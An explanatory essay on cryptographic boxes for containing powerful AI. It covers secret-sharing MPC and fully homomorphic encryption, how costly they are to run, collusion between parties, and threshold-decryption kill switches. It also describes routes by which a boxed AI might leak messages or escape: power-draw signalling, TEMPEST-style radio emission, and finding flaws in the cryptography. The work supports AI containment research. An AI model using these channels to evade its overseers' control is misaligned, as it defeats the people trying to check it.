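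Both protocols build on Adi Shamir's method for splitting a secret. The following example uses arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11, so 7 + 9 = 5.

Suppose the operator wants to split the secret 3 among Alice, Bob and Charlie. The operator picks a random slope between 0 and 10, say 2, and forms the line 3 + 2x. Alice gets the line's value at x = 1, Bob at x = 2 and Charlie at x = 3. These values, 5, 7 and 9, are called shares. The secret is the value at x = 0, which nobody gets.

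Alice learns nothing about the secret from her share alone. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 5; if it were 1, the slope would have to be 4. Each of the eleven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Since every slope was equally likely, every secret is too, and no amount of computation can help her narrow them down. But any two parties can work out the line. Alice and Bob know that it rises by 2 between x = 1 and x = 2, so at x = 0 it must be 5 − 2 = 3.

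The operator splits a second secret, 5, with the line 5 + 4x. The parties can then calculate with both secrets:

| | Alice (x = 1) | Bob (x = 2) | Charlie (x = 3) | Hidden value (x = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First secret, 3 + 2x | 5 | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| Second secret, 5 + 4x | 9 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Sum, 8 + 6x | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Product, 4 + 8x² | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |

To add two secrets, each party adds its two shares. The parties don't need to communicate, because the sum of two lines is another line and its value at x = 0 is the sum of the secrets.

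To multiply the secrets, each party multiplies their two shares. The hidden value is then 15, which is 4 modulo 11. But the product of two lines is a parabola, which takes three points to determine. If Alice and Bob treated their points 1 and 3 as lying on a line, they would get 1 − 2 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, instead of 4. All three parties together can still find the 4. But multiplying by another shared secret would give a cubic curve, which takes four points to determine, and there are only three parties.

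### Getting back to a line

The parties therefore have to turn the parabola back into a line with the same hidden value, and this takes communication. They can't simply publish their three points, since that would reveal the product. Terrisse's version hides it behind a random number, the mask:

1. Each party picks a random number and shares it twice, once on a random parabola and once on a random line. The parties add up the shares they receive. Each now holds two shares of the total, which is the mask, and nobody knows the mask itself. Suppose it is 6, on the parabola 6 + 3x + 5x² and the line 6 + 7x.
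2. Each party adds their point on the mask's parabola to their point on the product's parabola and publishes the result. From the three published numbers anyone can calculate the masked product, 4 + 6 = 10.
3. Each party subtracts their point on the mask's line from 10. The results lie on a line whose value at x = 0 is 10 − 6 = 4.

| | Alice | Bob | Charlie | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, on a parabola | 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
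| Mask, on a parabola | 3 | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum, published | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Mask, on a line | 2 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 minus the row above | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Publishing the 10 is safe because the mask works as a one-time pad. The mask also hides the shape of the product's parabola. Ben-Or and colleagues point out that this matters because a product of two lines is not a random parabola. For instance, it can always be factored, which is not true of many parabolas.

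To run a program made of logic gates, Terrisse replaced arithmetic modulo 11 with a number system of four elements in which anything added to itself gives 0. It needs four elements because the three parties and the secret each need their own value of x. For 0 and 1, addition is XOR and multiplication is AND, so XOR gates need no communication, but AND gates do.

### Why two parties are too few

With two parties this method fails at the first multiplication, because two points don't determine a parabola. Ben-Or and colleagues note that no method lets two players with one bit each compute the OR of their bits without leaking something, unless it relies on computational assumptions. The same is true of AND, for the following reason.

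Suppose Alice and Bob had a procedure that revealed the AND of their bits and nothing else. When Alice's bit is 0, the answer is 0 whatever Bob's bit is, so the messages must not depend on Bob's bit. Likewise, the messages must not depend on Alice's bit when Bob's is 0. Any given conversation therefore has the same probability under the inputs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0).

Each message depends only on the sender's bit, the sender's own random choices and the messages so far. The probability of a whole conversation is therefore the product of a factor that depends on Alice's bit and one that depends on Bob's. Changing Bob's bit while Alice has 0 doesn't change this probability, so Bob's factor must be the same for both his bits. By the same reasoning, Alice's factor is the same for both of hers. The input (1,1) must then produce the same conversations as the others, so the players can't tell that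 the answer is now 1.

This also rules out a box with two machines. If two machines could compute AND on shares without leaking, Alice and Bob could split their bits between them, run the gate and combine the result, which would give them the impossible procedure. That explains why Terrisse's search for functions that Kevin and Charlie could compute found only XORs.

### The box and its assumptions

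In Terrisse's proposal, the operator splits the AI's code into three shares and sends one to each party. The parties run a public interpreter on their shares and send back shares of the result, which the operator can combine to see the result. Splitting and combining take little computation, and the amount doesn't depend on how long the program runs.

The safety argument resembles Christiano's but doesn't assume that some computational problem is hard to solve. Alice's machine handles random-looking numbers with the same probability distribution whatever program the operator has split. Terrisse imagines that Alice's computer blows up because the code is dangerous. Alice would then have learned something about the code from her share alone, which the theorem rules out. The argument covers each machine separately but not two machines together, because two shares contain the whole program.

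Terrisse correctly describes the box as needing no computational assumptions, but it still needs other assumptions. In *The Spymasters Double-Agent Problem*, Chaum writes that all solutions to the general problem rest on two kinds of assumption, public-key cryptography and limited collusion between parties who can exchange messages secretly. Terrisse relies entirely on the second. This seems a good choice if the boxed AI may be better at mathematics than the people who chose the encryption, but a less attractive one if the main risk is that a cable or an employee lets the parties collude.

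The cables matter because, according to Chaum and colleagues, their protocol is only as strong as the channels between the parties. They suggest exchanging written notes or using conventional encryption. Notes are far too slow for running an AI. Conventional encryption with short keys would bring back the computational assumptions that Terrisse wanted to avoid, and a one-time pad would use up a new key bit for every bit of traffic. Terrisse instead proposes a single highly secured wire between each pair of sites.

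### What the demonstrations ran

Terrisse tested the protocol on cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all change at once by a fixed rule. Rule 60 sets each cell to the XOR of two neighbouring cells. Rule 110 also uses AND. Both Rule 110 and Conway's Game of Life, which uses a two-dimensional grid, can in principle run any program.

| Automaton | Gates | Speed under MPC |
|---|---|---|
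| Rule 60, 256 cells | XOR only | About 133,000 steps a second |
| Rule 110, 256 cells | XOR and AND | About 4,000 steps a second |
| Game of Life, a large growing pattern | XOR and AND | About 1 step a second, a third of the unprotected speed |

These runs show that the protocol gives correct results and can be fast on a single computer. Rule 110 was about 33 times slower than Rule 60, probably mostly because of its AND gates. The threefold slowdown for the Game of Life is surprisingly small, given how many random numbers each AND gate uses. It may look small partly because Python is slow enough to hide some of the protocol's overhead. The ratio is unlikely to be the same on hardware built for AI.

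Terrisse thought that FHE could hardly run a Game of Life grid of that size at all. *The Encrypted Game of Life Using Concrete Python*, a tutorial from Zama, which sells FHE software, is consistent with that view. Its example commands use a grid 100 cells wide for an unencrypted simulation but only 10 cells wide for the encrypted one, and it recommends a powerful machine for the encrypted run.

The demonstrations did not test secrecy. All three sets of shares were in one computer's memory, in separate lists, so anyone with access to that computer could have combined them. Terrisse also assumed that every party follows the protocol, and no real messages travelled between sites. The demonstrations did not include a neural network either. Rule 110 can imitate one in principle, but too indirectly to be practical.

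### Waiting for messages

The missing network matters because the parties have to exchange messages for the AND gates. If they waited for every gate in turn, an AI would hardly run at all. Terrisse lists three ways to reduce the waiting:

- The parties can prepare the masks before the run, because these don't depend on the data. Then they only have to wait for the published sums. Each mask works only once, so they need a very large supply.
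- AND gates that don't depend on each other can share a round of messages. The number of rounds is then the number of layers of AND gates, not the number of gates.
- With more parties, they can do several multiplications before returning to a line. Nine parties can determine a curve of degree 8, so they can let the degree go from 1 to 2, 4 and 8 and communicate only at every third layer.

Light sets a minimum for the waiting time that remains. The table assumes three parties, one message delay per layer and signals that travel in a straight line at the speed of light in a vacuum:

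| Distance between sites | One message | A million layers of AND gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 3.3 microseconds | 3.3 seconds |
| 100 km | 0.33 milliseconds | 5.6 minutes |
| 1,000 km | 3.3 milliseconds | 56 minutes |
| 12,756 km (the Earth's diameter) | 43 milliseconds | 12 hours |

Real cables would be slower, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and a cable to the other side of the world has to run about 20,000 km around the Earth. A million layers would then take more than a day.

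Each step of Rule 110 needs at least two layers of ANDs. With sites on opposite sides of the Earth, it could run at most about 12 steps a second, instead of 4,000. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and each depends on the ones before it, so the delays add up. If each fragment needed 10,000 layers (an illustrative figure), a hundred fragments would take 3.3 seconds with sites 1 km apart and 12 hours with sites on opposite sides of the Earth. Sending and processing the data would add to these times.

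Bar-Ilan and Beaver (1989), in *Non-cryptographic fault-tolerant computing in a constant number of rounds of interaction*, already considered it unacceptable in practice for the number of rounds to grow with the depth of the circuit. They found a method that keeps the expected number of rounds constant. Ben-Or and colleagues had also described a constant-round method for Boolean functions, but it may need exponentially long messages, which could take so long to send that having fewer rounds would help little. For a large AI, Terrisse's approach therefore favours sites a few kilometres apart, where leaks between sites are more likely than over longer distances.

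*Planning* and the 2026 post are both optimistic about speed, but *FHE Can't Save Us*, a LessWrong critique of cryptographic boxes, argues that MPC would make the computational overhead even worse. The critique considers MPC as a way to avoid leaving one operator in control of a powerful AI. If the parties shared control of an FHE box, the overhead of MPC would be added to that of FHE. Terrisse replaces FHE altogether, so the objection is weaker against his design.

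### When the parties stop behaving

The three-party protocol protects the program from any one party who is curious. If two of them pool their shares, they can read everything. Ben-Or and colleagues proved the general limits. Against parties who follow the protocol but compare notes, the secret is safe as long as fewer than half of them do so. If some parties may also send false messages, fewer than a third may be dishonest. In whole numbers:

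| Number of parties | How many may compare notes | How many may cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |

A three-party scheme has no general protection against even one cheater. The AI can't easily make a machine cheat from inside, since the machine sees only random-looking shares, but a hacker, a bug or a dishonest employee could. Adding a fourth party and using the more elaborate protocols of 1988 would protect against one cheater. In Chaum and colleagues' version, the parties must first commit to their inputs and prove that they have handed out consistent shares, which requires more messages.

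Extra parties also increase the amount of communication. Damgård and Nielsen's *Scalable and Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation* gives a protocol for parties who don't cheat, and its communication grows in proportion to the number of gates times the number of parties. The operator also can't use the same extra parties to get both the full reduction in rounds and the full protection against collusion. Nine parties can skip two out of three rounds only if the secrets start on lines, and any two of the nine can then read them. To be safe against four parties pooling their shares, the secrets must start on curves of degree 4. The first multiplication then gives degree 8, and the parties have to communicate after every layer.

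Collusion is mainly a problem with people. The parties know that they are running a powerful AI, and two of them might agree to look inside out of curiosity, for money or because they have come to feel sorry for it. The key holder of an FHE box may be tempted in the same way, but can keep the key in a safe or destroy it. In Terrisse's box, any two machines together hold enough information to reveal the computation for as long as the program runs. Chaum's paper on double agents offers a partial remedy, a protocol that is unconditionally secure against minorities and cryptographically secure against majorities, so two colluding parties would also have to break the cryptography.

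The possibility of collusion has one advantage. In *Disproving and partially fixing*, Terrisse worried that an efficient way to encrypt programs would let criminals train a dangerous AI on rented cloud computers without anyone noticing. With three-party MPC, authorities who suspected this could order two of the three hosting companies to combine their shares. They would have no such option if a single company ran the program under FHE and only the customer had the key.

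### Leaks between the machines

The power draw of two machines can also combine their shares by accident. Suppose the operator splits a hidden bit m into a random bit k and the bit m ⊕ k, and gives one to each machine. Each machine draws one extra watt when its bit is 1. Either machine alone draws the extra watt half the time, whatever m is. But if m is 1, exactly one of the two bits is 1, so the machines together always draw one extra watt. If m is 0, the bits are equal, so the total is zero or two. Anyone who measures the machines' total power can therefore learn m, and an AI that controls m can use it to send a message.

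Physical leaks are therefore more dangerous here than in Christiano's scheme, where the machine that runs the AI can leak freely because its ciphertext is safe to publish. With MPC, it is safe to publish the data from one machine but not from two. Terrisse's machines must be isolated from one another, and it must be impossible for anyone to pick up signals from more than one.

He took his main warning from the 131-B2, a cipher machine that Bell Telephone built and the US Army and Navy used in the Second World War to encrypt messages with a one-time pad. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed that an oscilloscope in another part of the laboratory showed a spike whenever the machine combined the message with the key, and that the spikes revealed the message. The Army was sceptical, so Bell's engineers set up in a building about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre in New York and recorded its signals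 for an hour. According to the history site Cipher Machines and Cryptology, they recovered 75 percent of the text within three hours.

How far the signals carried is uncertain. Terrisse wrote in 2023 that people could pick up the message more than 800 metres away, but later added a note that he could find no credible source for the figure. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a hobbyist's site, gives a range of at least half a mile, about the same distance. The New York test is enough to show that a machine using a perfect cipher can leak its message across a street.

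The 131-B2 leaked because one machine handled both the message and the key. Alice, Bob and Charlie each have only one share, so none of their machines can leak the program in that way on its own. The operator's computer can, because it splits the code at the start and combines the result at the end.

*TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) describes how a program on a computer without a network connection can display an image designed to make the video cable emit radio signals. Ordinary receivers for LoRa, a common long-range radio standard, can pick these up as valid data packets. An AI in a normal sandbox might use this trick if it could control the screen. An AI that exists only as shares couldn't do so from one machine, because it can't control what that machine's share looks like. An outsider who had infected two of the machines could still use the trick to bring their shares together.

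Terrisse knows of leaks confirmed at up to 87.5 metres and others suspected of reaching hundreds of metres. He recommends at least one kilometre between the machines but admits that this may not be enough. He also suggests disconnecting each computer from all other networks, putting it in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks electromagnetic fields), using signal jammers and building underground. None of this is certain to work. He cites Mordechai Guri's demonstrations of getting data out of disconnected computers, including some inside Faraday cages. The sites also cannot be fully disconnected from one another, because their machines must exchange messages by wire for every layer of AND gates.

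In 2023, when he still expected the quantum scheme to work, Terrisse estimated that even if someone built the box, proved its secrecy and convinced thousands of cryptographers that it was sound, a superintelligence would still have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw. The figure is a guess about a different design, but he based it on the history of the 131-B2, which applies at least as well to three machines that must never leak information to one another. He thought the remaining 5% made the work worth doing.

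## What it would cost to run a large AI model encrypted

The security proofs for cryptographic boxes do not cover how long a boxed AI would take to run. The critique *FHE Can't Save Us*, published in August 2024 and later rewritten, estimates the overhead of FHE at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times. The critic concludes that nobody will box a powerful AI this way in time for it to matter. In one of the comparisons behind the estimate, a small network that recognises handwritten digits took 1.8 seconds per image under FHE and 0.91 milliseconds unencrypted on the critic's laptop, a factor of about 2,000.

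In 2017 Andrew Trask's tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* showed how to train a tiny network while keeping its weights, the numbers it learns, encrypted. In *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, Terrisse notes that this method relies on computational assumptions. Researchers have since provided better evidence by running language models with billions of weights on encrypted text.

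### Language models on encrypted text

Most of these systems use CKKS, an FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic on real numbers. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and adds or multiplies them all at once, which suits neural networks. It has no direct way to divide or find a maximum, so programmers approximate such operations with polynomials.

Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Cerium*, ran three networks on Nvidia GPUs, the chips that most AI models run on. The largest was Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. It read a prompt of 128 tokens (words or word fragments) and produced the first token of its reply. The times are for a single B200 GPU:

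| Network | Task | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Classify a small image | 0.002 s | 0.456 s | About 230 times |
| BERT-Base | Process 128 tokens | 0.005 s | 28.3 s | About 5,700 times |
| Llama 3 8B | Read 128 tokens, write one | 0.02 s | 241 s | About 12,000 times |

The unencrypted times are so short that, because of rounding, the true overhead for Llama 3 8B could be anywhere from about 10,000 to 16,000 times. The small image network probably has a lower overhead because it leaves most of the GPU idle when it runs unencrypted. The overhead also depends heavily on the baseline. An ordinary processor takes 1.5 seconds for the unencrypted Llama task, and the encrypted GPU run is only 160 times slower than that. *WHET* (2026), which proposes a chip for FHE, cites an image network that ran over 30,000 times slower under encryption. On the whole these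 results support the critic's range, at least for language models.

But none of these systems is a full cryptographic box, which would encrypt the AI itself, as Christiano's scheme does. Jayashankar and colleagues encrypt the user's prompt but leave the model's weights readable, because they want to protect users from the company that runs the model. The model's computation on the encrypted prompt stays hidden from the machine running it, but anyone who breaks into that machine can copy the model and run it outside the box.

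Encrypting the weights too would take more computation and memory. Multiplying two ciphertexts takes longer than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. The weights of Llama 3 8B normally take up about 16 gigabytes, but 112 terabytes in the form that CKKS computes with. Jayashankar and colleagues compress this to 982 gigabytes by exploiting repetition in the encoded numbers. Encryption would hide that repetition, and a ciphertext consists of two polynomials, whereas an encoded weight needs only one. Encrypted weights in the same layout would therefore take up about 224 terabytes. A different layout might need less memory, but probably more computation. The figure of 12,000 times is therefore likely to be an underestimate for a real box.

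### Writing a reply

The model has to repeat this work for every token in a longer reply. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) report less than 100 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on a GPU. Their system stores encrypted intermediate results for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to recompute them.

This system doesn't choose the next token under encryption, however. To write text with it, the key holder has to decrypt the model's scores for the possible next tokens, pick one, encrypt it and send it back. That would defeat the purpose of a box, because every token would leave the encryption before an output gate had checked anything.

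Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, built what they describe as the first GPU system to keep the whole decoding loop encrypted under CKKS. They tested it on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, using one H100 GPU. The model took 4,630 seconds to read a short prompt, and then 544 seconds for each further token, or 6.6 tokens an hour. BERT-Base, a model of similar size, takes about 0.007 seconds unencrypted on the same kind of GPU, so the encrypted system is very roughly 80,000 times slower. Kanpak and Unat calculate that letting the key holder choose the tokens, instead of choosing them under encryption, would save only 2.2% of the server's time.

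The operator must also fix the number of tokens in advance, because the server cannot detect when the model has finished. Jeremy Kun (2024), in *fhe overview*, notes that every FHE program has to run for as long as its worst-case input requires. If an answer might need 10,000 tokens, the operator has to pay for 10,000 even if the answer takes only ten.

The approximations in CKKS occasionally change the output. Kanpak and Unat gave nanoGPT, an even smaller model, one prompt of each length from 40 to 52 tokens. The encrypted version chose the same tokens as the unencrypted one at every length except 48. One wrong token can ruin a formal proof or a computer program, the kinds of output an automatic gate can check best. CKKS is also vulnerable to an attack that recovers the key from decrypted results. Kanpak and Unat avoid it by never returning decrypted results to the server, and a box's operator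 would have to be just as careful with them.

Estimates for larger models vary widely. For Llama 3 8B, Kanpak and Unat project at least 1,569 seconds per token, even with all their optimisations. The timings in *MOAI* (2026) add up to about 24 seconds for each of the model's 32 layers, or about 770 seconds per token. Much of the gap between Kanpak and Unat's projection and Yu and colleagues' result may come from the speed of bootstrapping, which takes Kanpak and Unat 368 milliseconds on an H100 and Jayashankar and colleagues only 19.5. At the faster speed, the 4,260 bootstraps that Kanpak and Unat expect for each token would take 83 seconds. This calculation is rough, since the two groups use different settings, but it agrees with Yu and colleagues' figure. Faster bootstrapping would help the *MOAI* design less, because bootstrapping takes only about 14% of its time and matrix multiplications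 take most of the rest.

### Nine seconds for one multiplication

The critic also says that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds. That is plausible for a scheme that works gate by gate. Kun estimates that such a scheme needs about a millisecond per gate without special hardware. Long multiplication of two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 6,000 gates, so running the gates one after another would take about 6 seconds. An ordinary processor carries out a whole instruction in about a nanosecond, so Kun concludes that a program broken down naively into gates would run at least a million times slower under FHE.

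Neural networks can use a faster method. Each of Kanpak and Unat's ciphertexts holds 16,384 numbers, and each bootstrap allows 13 multiplications in a row. If every slot is in use, bootstrapping takes about 1.7 microseconds per multiplication, millions of times less than 9 seconds. The comparison is uneven because it sets approximate numbers on a GPU against exact integers, but neural networks use approximate numbers.

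### Does the cost double with every layer?

The critic overestimates the computation FHE requires, claiming that it grows roughly as λ⁴ · 2^L, where λ is a security parameter of about 128 and L is the depth of the circuit. At a depth of 100, this formula gives about 3 × 10^38 operations, which would take a computer doing 10^15 operations a second about 10^16 years. GPT-2 small's circuit is probably deeper than that, yet the model produces an encrypted token in nine minutes.

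The formula is roughly right for the whole-number scheme without bootstrapping. If the noise starts at 7, squaring the ciphertext three times raises it to 49, then 2,401, then 5,764,801. The number of digits roughly doubles each time, so the secret key would need about twice as many digits for every extra layer of multiplications.

Bootstrapping prevents this by bringing the noise back down to the same level however deep the computation has gone. Each gate then takes as much computation at depth ten million as at depth ten, so the total is the number of gates times the computation per gate. Bootstrapping therefore removes the exponential growth, much of which the critic attributes to it.

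Kanpak and Unat's measurements confirm this. In their formula, which closely matches the measurements, the number of bootstraps grows in proportion to the number of layers in the model. Before optimisation, a token takes 3,814 bootstraps on nanoGPT, which has six layers, and about three times as many (11,751) on GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers and is also wider. If the number doubled with each layer, the six extra layers alone would have multiplied it by 64.

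### Can new chips close the gap?

The critic allows that specialised chips might eventually reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, given several breakthroughs in algorithms and manufacturing. An earlier version of the critique allowed for as little as 1 to 10 times. The evidence for such chips comes mostly from simulations. Jayashankar and colleagues compared their GPU system with published chip designs, all of which existed only in simulation. The fastest design would be about 4.4 times as fast as eight B200 GPUs.

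Eight B200s process the encrypted Llama prompt in 43 seconds. A system 4.4 times faster would take about 10 seconds, roughly 500 times as long as the unencrypted run on one GPU. Jayashankar and colleagues add that the existing designs couldn't run Llama 3 8B because the model doesn't fit in their memory. Other recent speedups are smaller. *WHET* reports an average speedup of 1.84 times over a strong earlier design. *AscendFHE* (2026) adapts encrypted inference to existing AI chips and makes it 1.59 to 2 times faster than an earlier method on the same chips.

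Better GPUs speed up unencrypted models too. On three successive generations of Nvidia GPUs (the A100, H100 and B200), the encrypted Llama task took 555, 370 and 241 seconds, while the unencrypted one took 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 seconds. Encryption therefore made the task about 12,000 to 14,000 times slower on all three.

Software has made a bigger difference. On four A100s, Jayashankar and colleagues needed 155 seconds for a task that would have taken an earlier system, NEXUS, an estimated 13,271 seconds. The 86-fold improvement is approximate because the NEXUS figure is a sum of separate timings scaled up to a longer prompt. Even so, it counts against the critic's view that the overhead is fundamental to encryption and engineers can reduce it only slightly. Some overhead is unavoidable, but nobody knows how much. In *frequently asked questions about fhe*, Kun expects encrypted language models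 to remain impractical until perhaps 2030 or 2035, and he is not sure they will ever do better than a model running on the user's own device.

### From one second to a long task

The following table shows how long a computation would take on the same hardware at both ends of the critic's range and at the overhead measured for Llama 3 8B:

| Unencrypted | At 1,000 times | At 12,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
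|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 3.3 hours | 11.6 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 8.3 days | 1.9 years |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 1.4 years | 114 years |
| 8 hours | 11 months | 11 years | 913 years |

An operator could wait for a short answer, but a long task would be impractical. An AI agent that writes 100,000 tokens would take almost four months at 100 seconds per token, and about five years at 1,569 seconds. Both speeds are optimistic, because each token takes more computation as the preceding text grows. For Mistral-7B, which is about the size of Llama 3 8B, Kanpak and Unat project that a token takes 31 times as much computation after 2,048 tokens as after 32.

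Agents also use other software. If a boxed agent sent a command to an outside program, someone would have to decrypt the command first, so the agent's files and tools would have to be inside the encryption as well. Much of that software performs exact operations on bits, for which Kun's factor of a million is a better guide than the figures for neural networks.

For a single question, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price. Assuming a GPU rents for $3 an hour, an hour of computation that takes 12,000 times as long when encrypted would cost $36,000. A company might well pay that for an important answer, but on one GPU it would have to wait 500 days. The speedup from adding GPUs is limited. Eight B200s ran the encrypted Llama task 5.6 times as fast as one, while Kanpak and Unat cut the time per token on nanoGPT by only 9 to 13% with two to four GPUs.

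The critic's case is strongest for training. The critic assumes that the operator encrypts the AI's whole development, including training and safety tests, and decrypts the model only if it passes. At a 12,000-fold slowdown, a 100-day training run would take about 3,300 years on the same hardware. Christiano's scheme starts from finished code, so the operator only has to encrypt a run. This takes far less computation, but an AI that its developers trained unencrypted has already run outside the box. And if Christiano's Hal improved itself by training a new model, the operator would have to run that training encrypted after all.

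### Would anyone pay for it?

Even if the overhead fell to tenfold, the critic doubts that AI companies would accept it. They build powerful models to deploy them, and containment restricts deployment. Training a leading model already costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a tenfold overhead would mean buying ten times the computing power. The critic therefore expects no company to adopt cryptographic boxes voluntarily and sees no regulator able to require them.

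This argument is convincing for commercial products, where a competitor without a box would be faster and cheaper. It is less convincing for a model that its developers would otherwise be too afraid to run, because a single answer from it might be worth a high price. Such uses would be rare, however, and they wouldn't protect anyone from the models that companies do deploy.

There is some commercial demand for FHE. Jayashankar and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use encrypted models to analyse patient records without showing them to the model's provider, and that law firms could do the same with their clients' documents. Such customers could pay for faster FHE, but they need encrypted prompts, not encrypted weights. Kun thinks most companies wouldn't want to give up analysing their users' data, which would limit even this demand.

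### Who holds the key

The critic also worries about what happens if the box works. Whoever has the decryption key and controls the tests that an output must pass decides whether and when anyone can use a superintelligence. The critic thinks this much power in one company or government could be as dangerous as a misaligned AI.

The danger is real, but it comes from exclusive access to a powerful AI, so a company that keeps an unencrypted model to itself has the same power. A key holder who can only get a yes or no out of the box has considerably less power. Encryption also lets several people share the power, and the critic proposes threshold decryption for this.

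Threshold decryption can hide the secret key in a line or curve, the same way Terrisse's parties hide their data. Suppose each of five key holders gets one point on a curve that takes three points to determine. Any three of them can decrypt, and any two learn nothing. Each holder uses their own point to compute part of the decryption, and combining three parts gives the answer without anyone having to put the key back together.

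*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes using such shares to shut an AI off. Custodians monitor an encrypted AI's inputs and outputs, and if it behaves badly, they destroy enough shares that nobody can decrypt its output. With five shares and a threshold of three, they would have to destroy three. According to the paper, someone might steal enough shares to release the AI, or the AI might break the cryptography.

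Any three of the five key holders could also collude to decrypt an answer that the output gate had rejected. The critic has considered making all decrypted output public, which would make secret misuse harder but expose everyone to whatever the AI had written.

In the critic's full scheme, the parties also run the encrypted AI together under MPC, which the critic expects to multiply the computation by roughly another 100 or more. With an FHE overhead of 12,000 times, a further factor of 100 would bring the total to 1.2 million times. Most of this extra overhead seems avoidable. FHE already hides the computation from the machine that runs it, so one machine can do the work. The parties then have to cooperate only to create the keys and decrypt the result, and the amount of computation this takes doesn't depend on how long the AI runs. MPC could still help ensure that the machine runs the agreed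 program.

This factor of 100 and the threefold slowdown of Terrisse's Game of Life measure different things, so they don't conflict. The critic estimated the slowdown MPC would add to a computation already under FHE, including the communication between the parties. Terrisse used no FHE and had no network delay.

Neither figure comes from a language model. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B using secret sharing among three parties instead of FHE. The model took about five minutes to produce a token, thousands of times longer than without protection, a slowdown in the same range as that of the FHE systems.

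## When an AI attacks the cryptography: the HAWK result of July 2026

Christiano's box is secure only while nobody has a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind its encryption. An early objection to such boxes was that a superintelligence would find a way to solve that problem quickly.

On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The attack is the first strong evidence for the objection. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the work on the attack, and that a year earlier language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers.

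### A square grid in disguise

HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature schemes now in use. In a signature scheme, the owner of a private key uses it to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the public key. In May 2026 the US standards agency NIST listed HAWK among the candidates in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*.

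HAWK hides a simple lattice behind a complicated description. One simple lattice is the grid of all points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. The steps (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach every point of it, but so do (2, 1) and (1, 1). Someone can keep the second pair secret and publish only their squared lengths, 5 and 2, and their dot product, 3, which together with the lengths fixes the angle between them. An attacker can try to recover the simple description by looking for combinations of the two steps that have length 1. The first step minus the second is one such combination, because its squared length is 5 − 2 × 3 + 2 = 1.

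That is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, hides a grid in 1,024 dimensions. Recognising that two differently described lattices have the same shape is called the lattice isomorphism problem.

Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had shown in *HAWK* that an attacker who knew an unexpected symmetry of the hidden lattice could recover the private key by working in at most half as many dimensions. A symmetry moves the lattice onto itself, as a quarter turn does with a square grid. They didn't know whether an attacker could find such a symmetry from the public key, but Mythos Preview found one.

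### Sixty hours and $100,000

HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Several copies of the model worked together on the attack in a sandbox with mathematical software and published papers. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not a specialist in lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. Anthropic says the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

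The attack reduces the estimated work of recovering a private key as follows. The last two rows count logic gates:

| Version | Purpose | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Test target for attackers | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2^288 | 2^182 |

The attack reduces the work needed to break HAWK-256 by a factor of about 67 million, which makes it practical. The expected time is three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK-512 remains out of reach, since a computer evaluating 10^15 gates a second would need about ten billion years to break it.

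Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. This describes the hardest step more accurately than the total work. For HAWK-512, the attack reduces that step from 513 dimensions to 257, according to the formulas in Straznickas and Weis (2026), *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, and in earlier work. The exponents in the table fall by only 28 to 41 percent.

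The designers withdrew HAWK from the NIST process on 29 July, a day after the public announcement. Anthropic had shown them the attack in June. Doubling the key size would restore the lost security, but they said doing so would make HAWK uncompetitive, since its main attraction was efficiency.

Human researchers were already close. Van Gent says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, points to three or four earlier attacks that nearly succeeded and someone who reached similar results later the same week. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted on 30 July, presents another attack that reduces the hardest step for HAWK-512 to 385 dimensions, a smaller improvement than the model's.

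Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, considers the HAWK result very meaningful because the scheme had a real chance of becoming a standard. On his blog, Cryptography Engineering, he notes that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools, which he thinks AI is particularly good at. The result is therefore good evidence that an AI can cheaply find an attack that experts have missed, but much weaker evidence that it can break a problem on which experts have made little progress.

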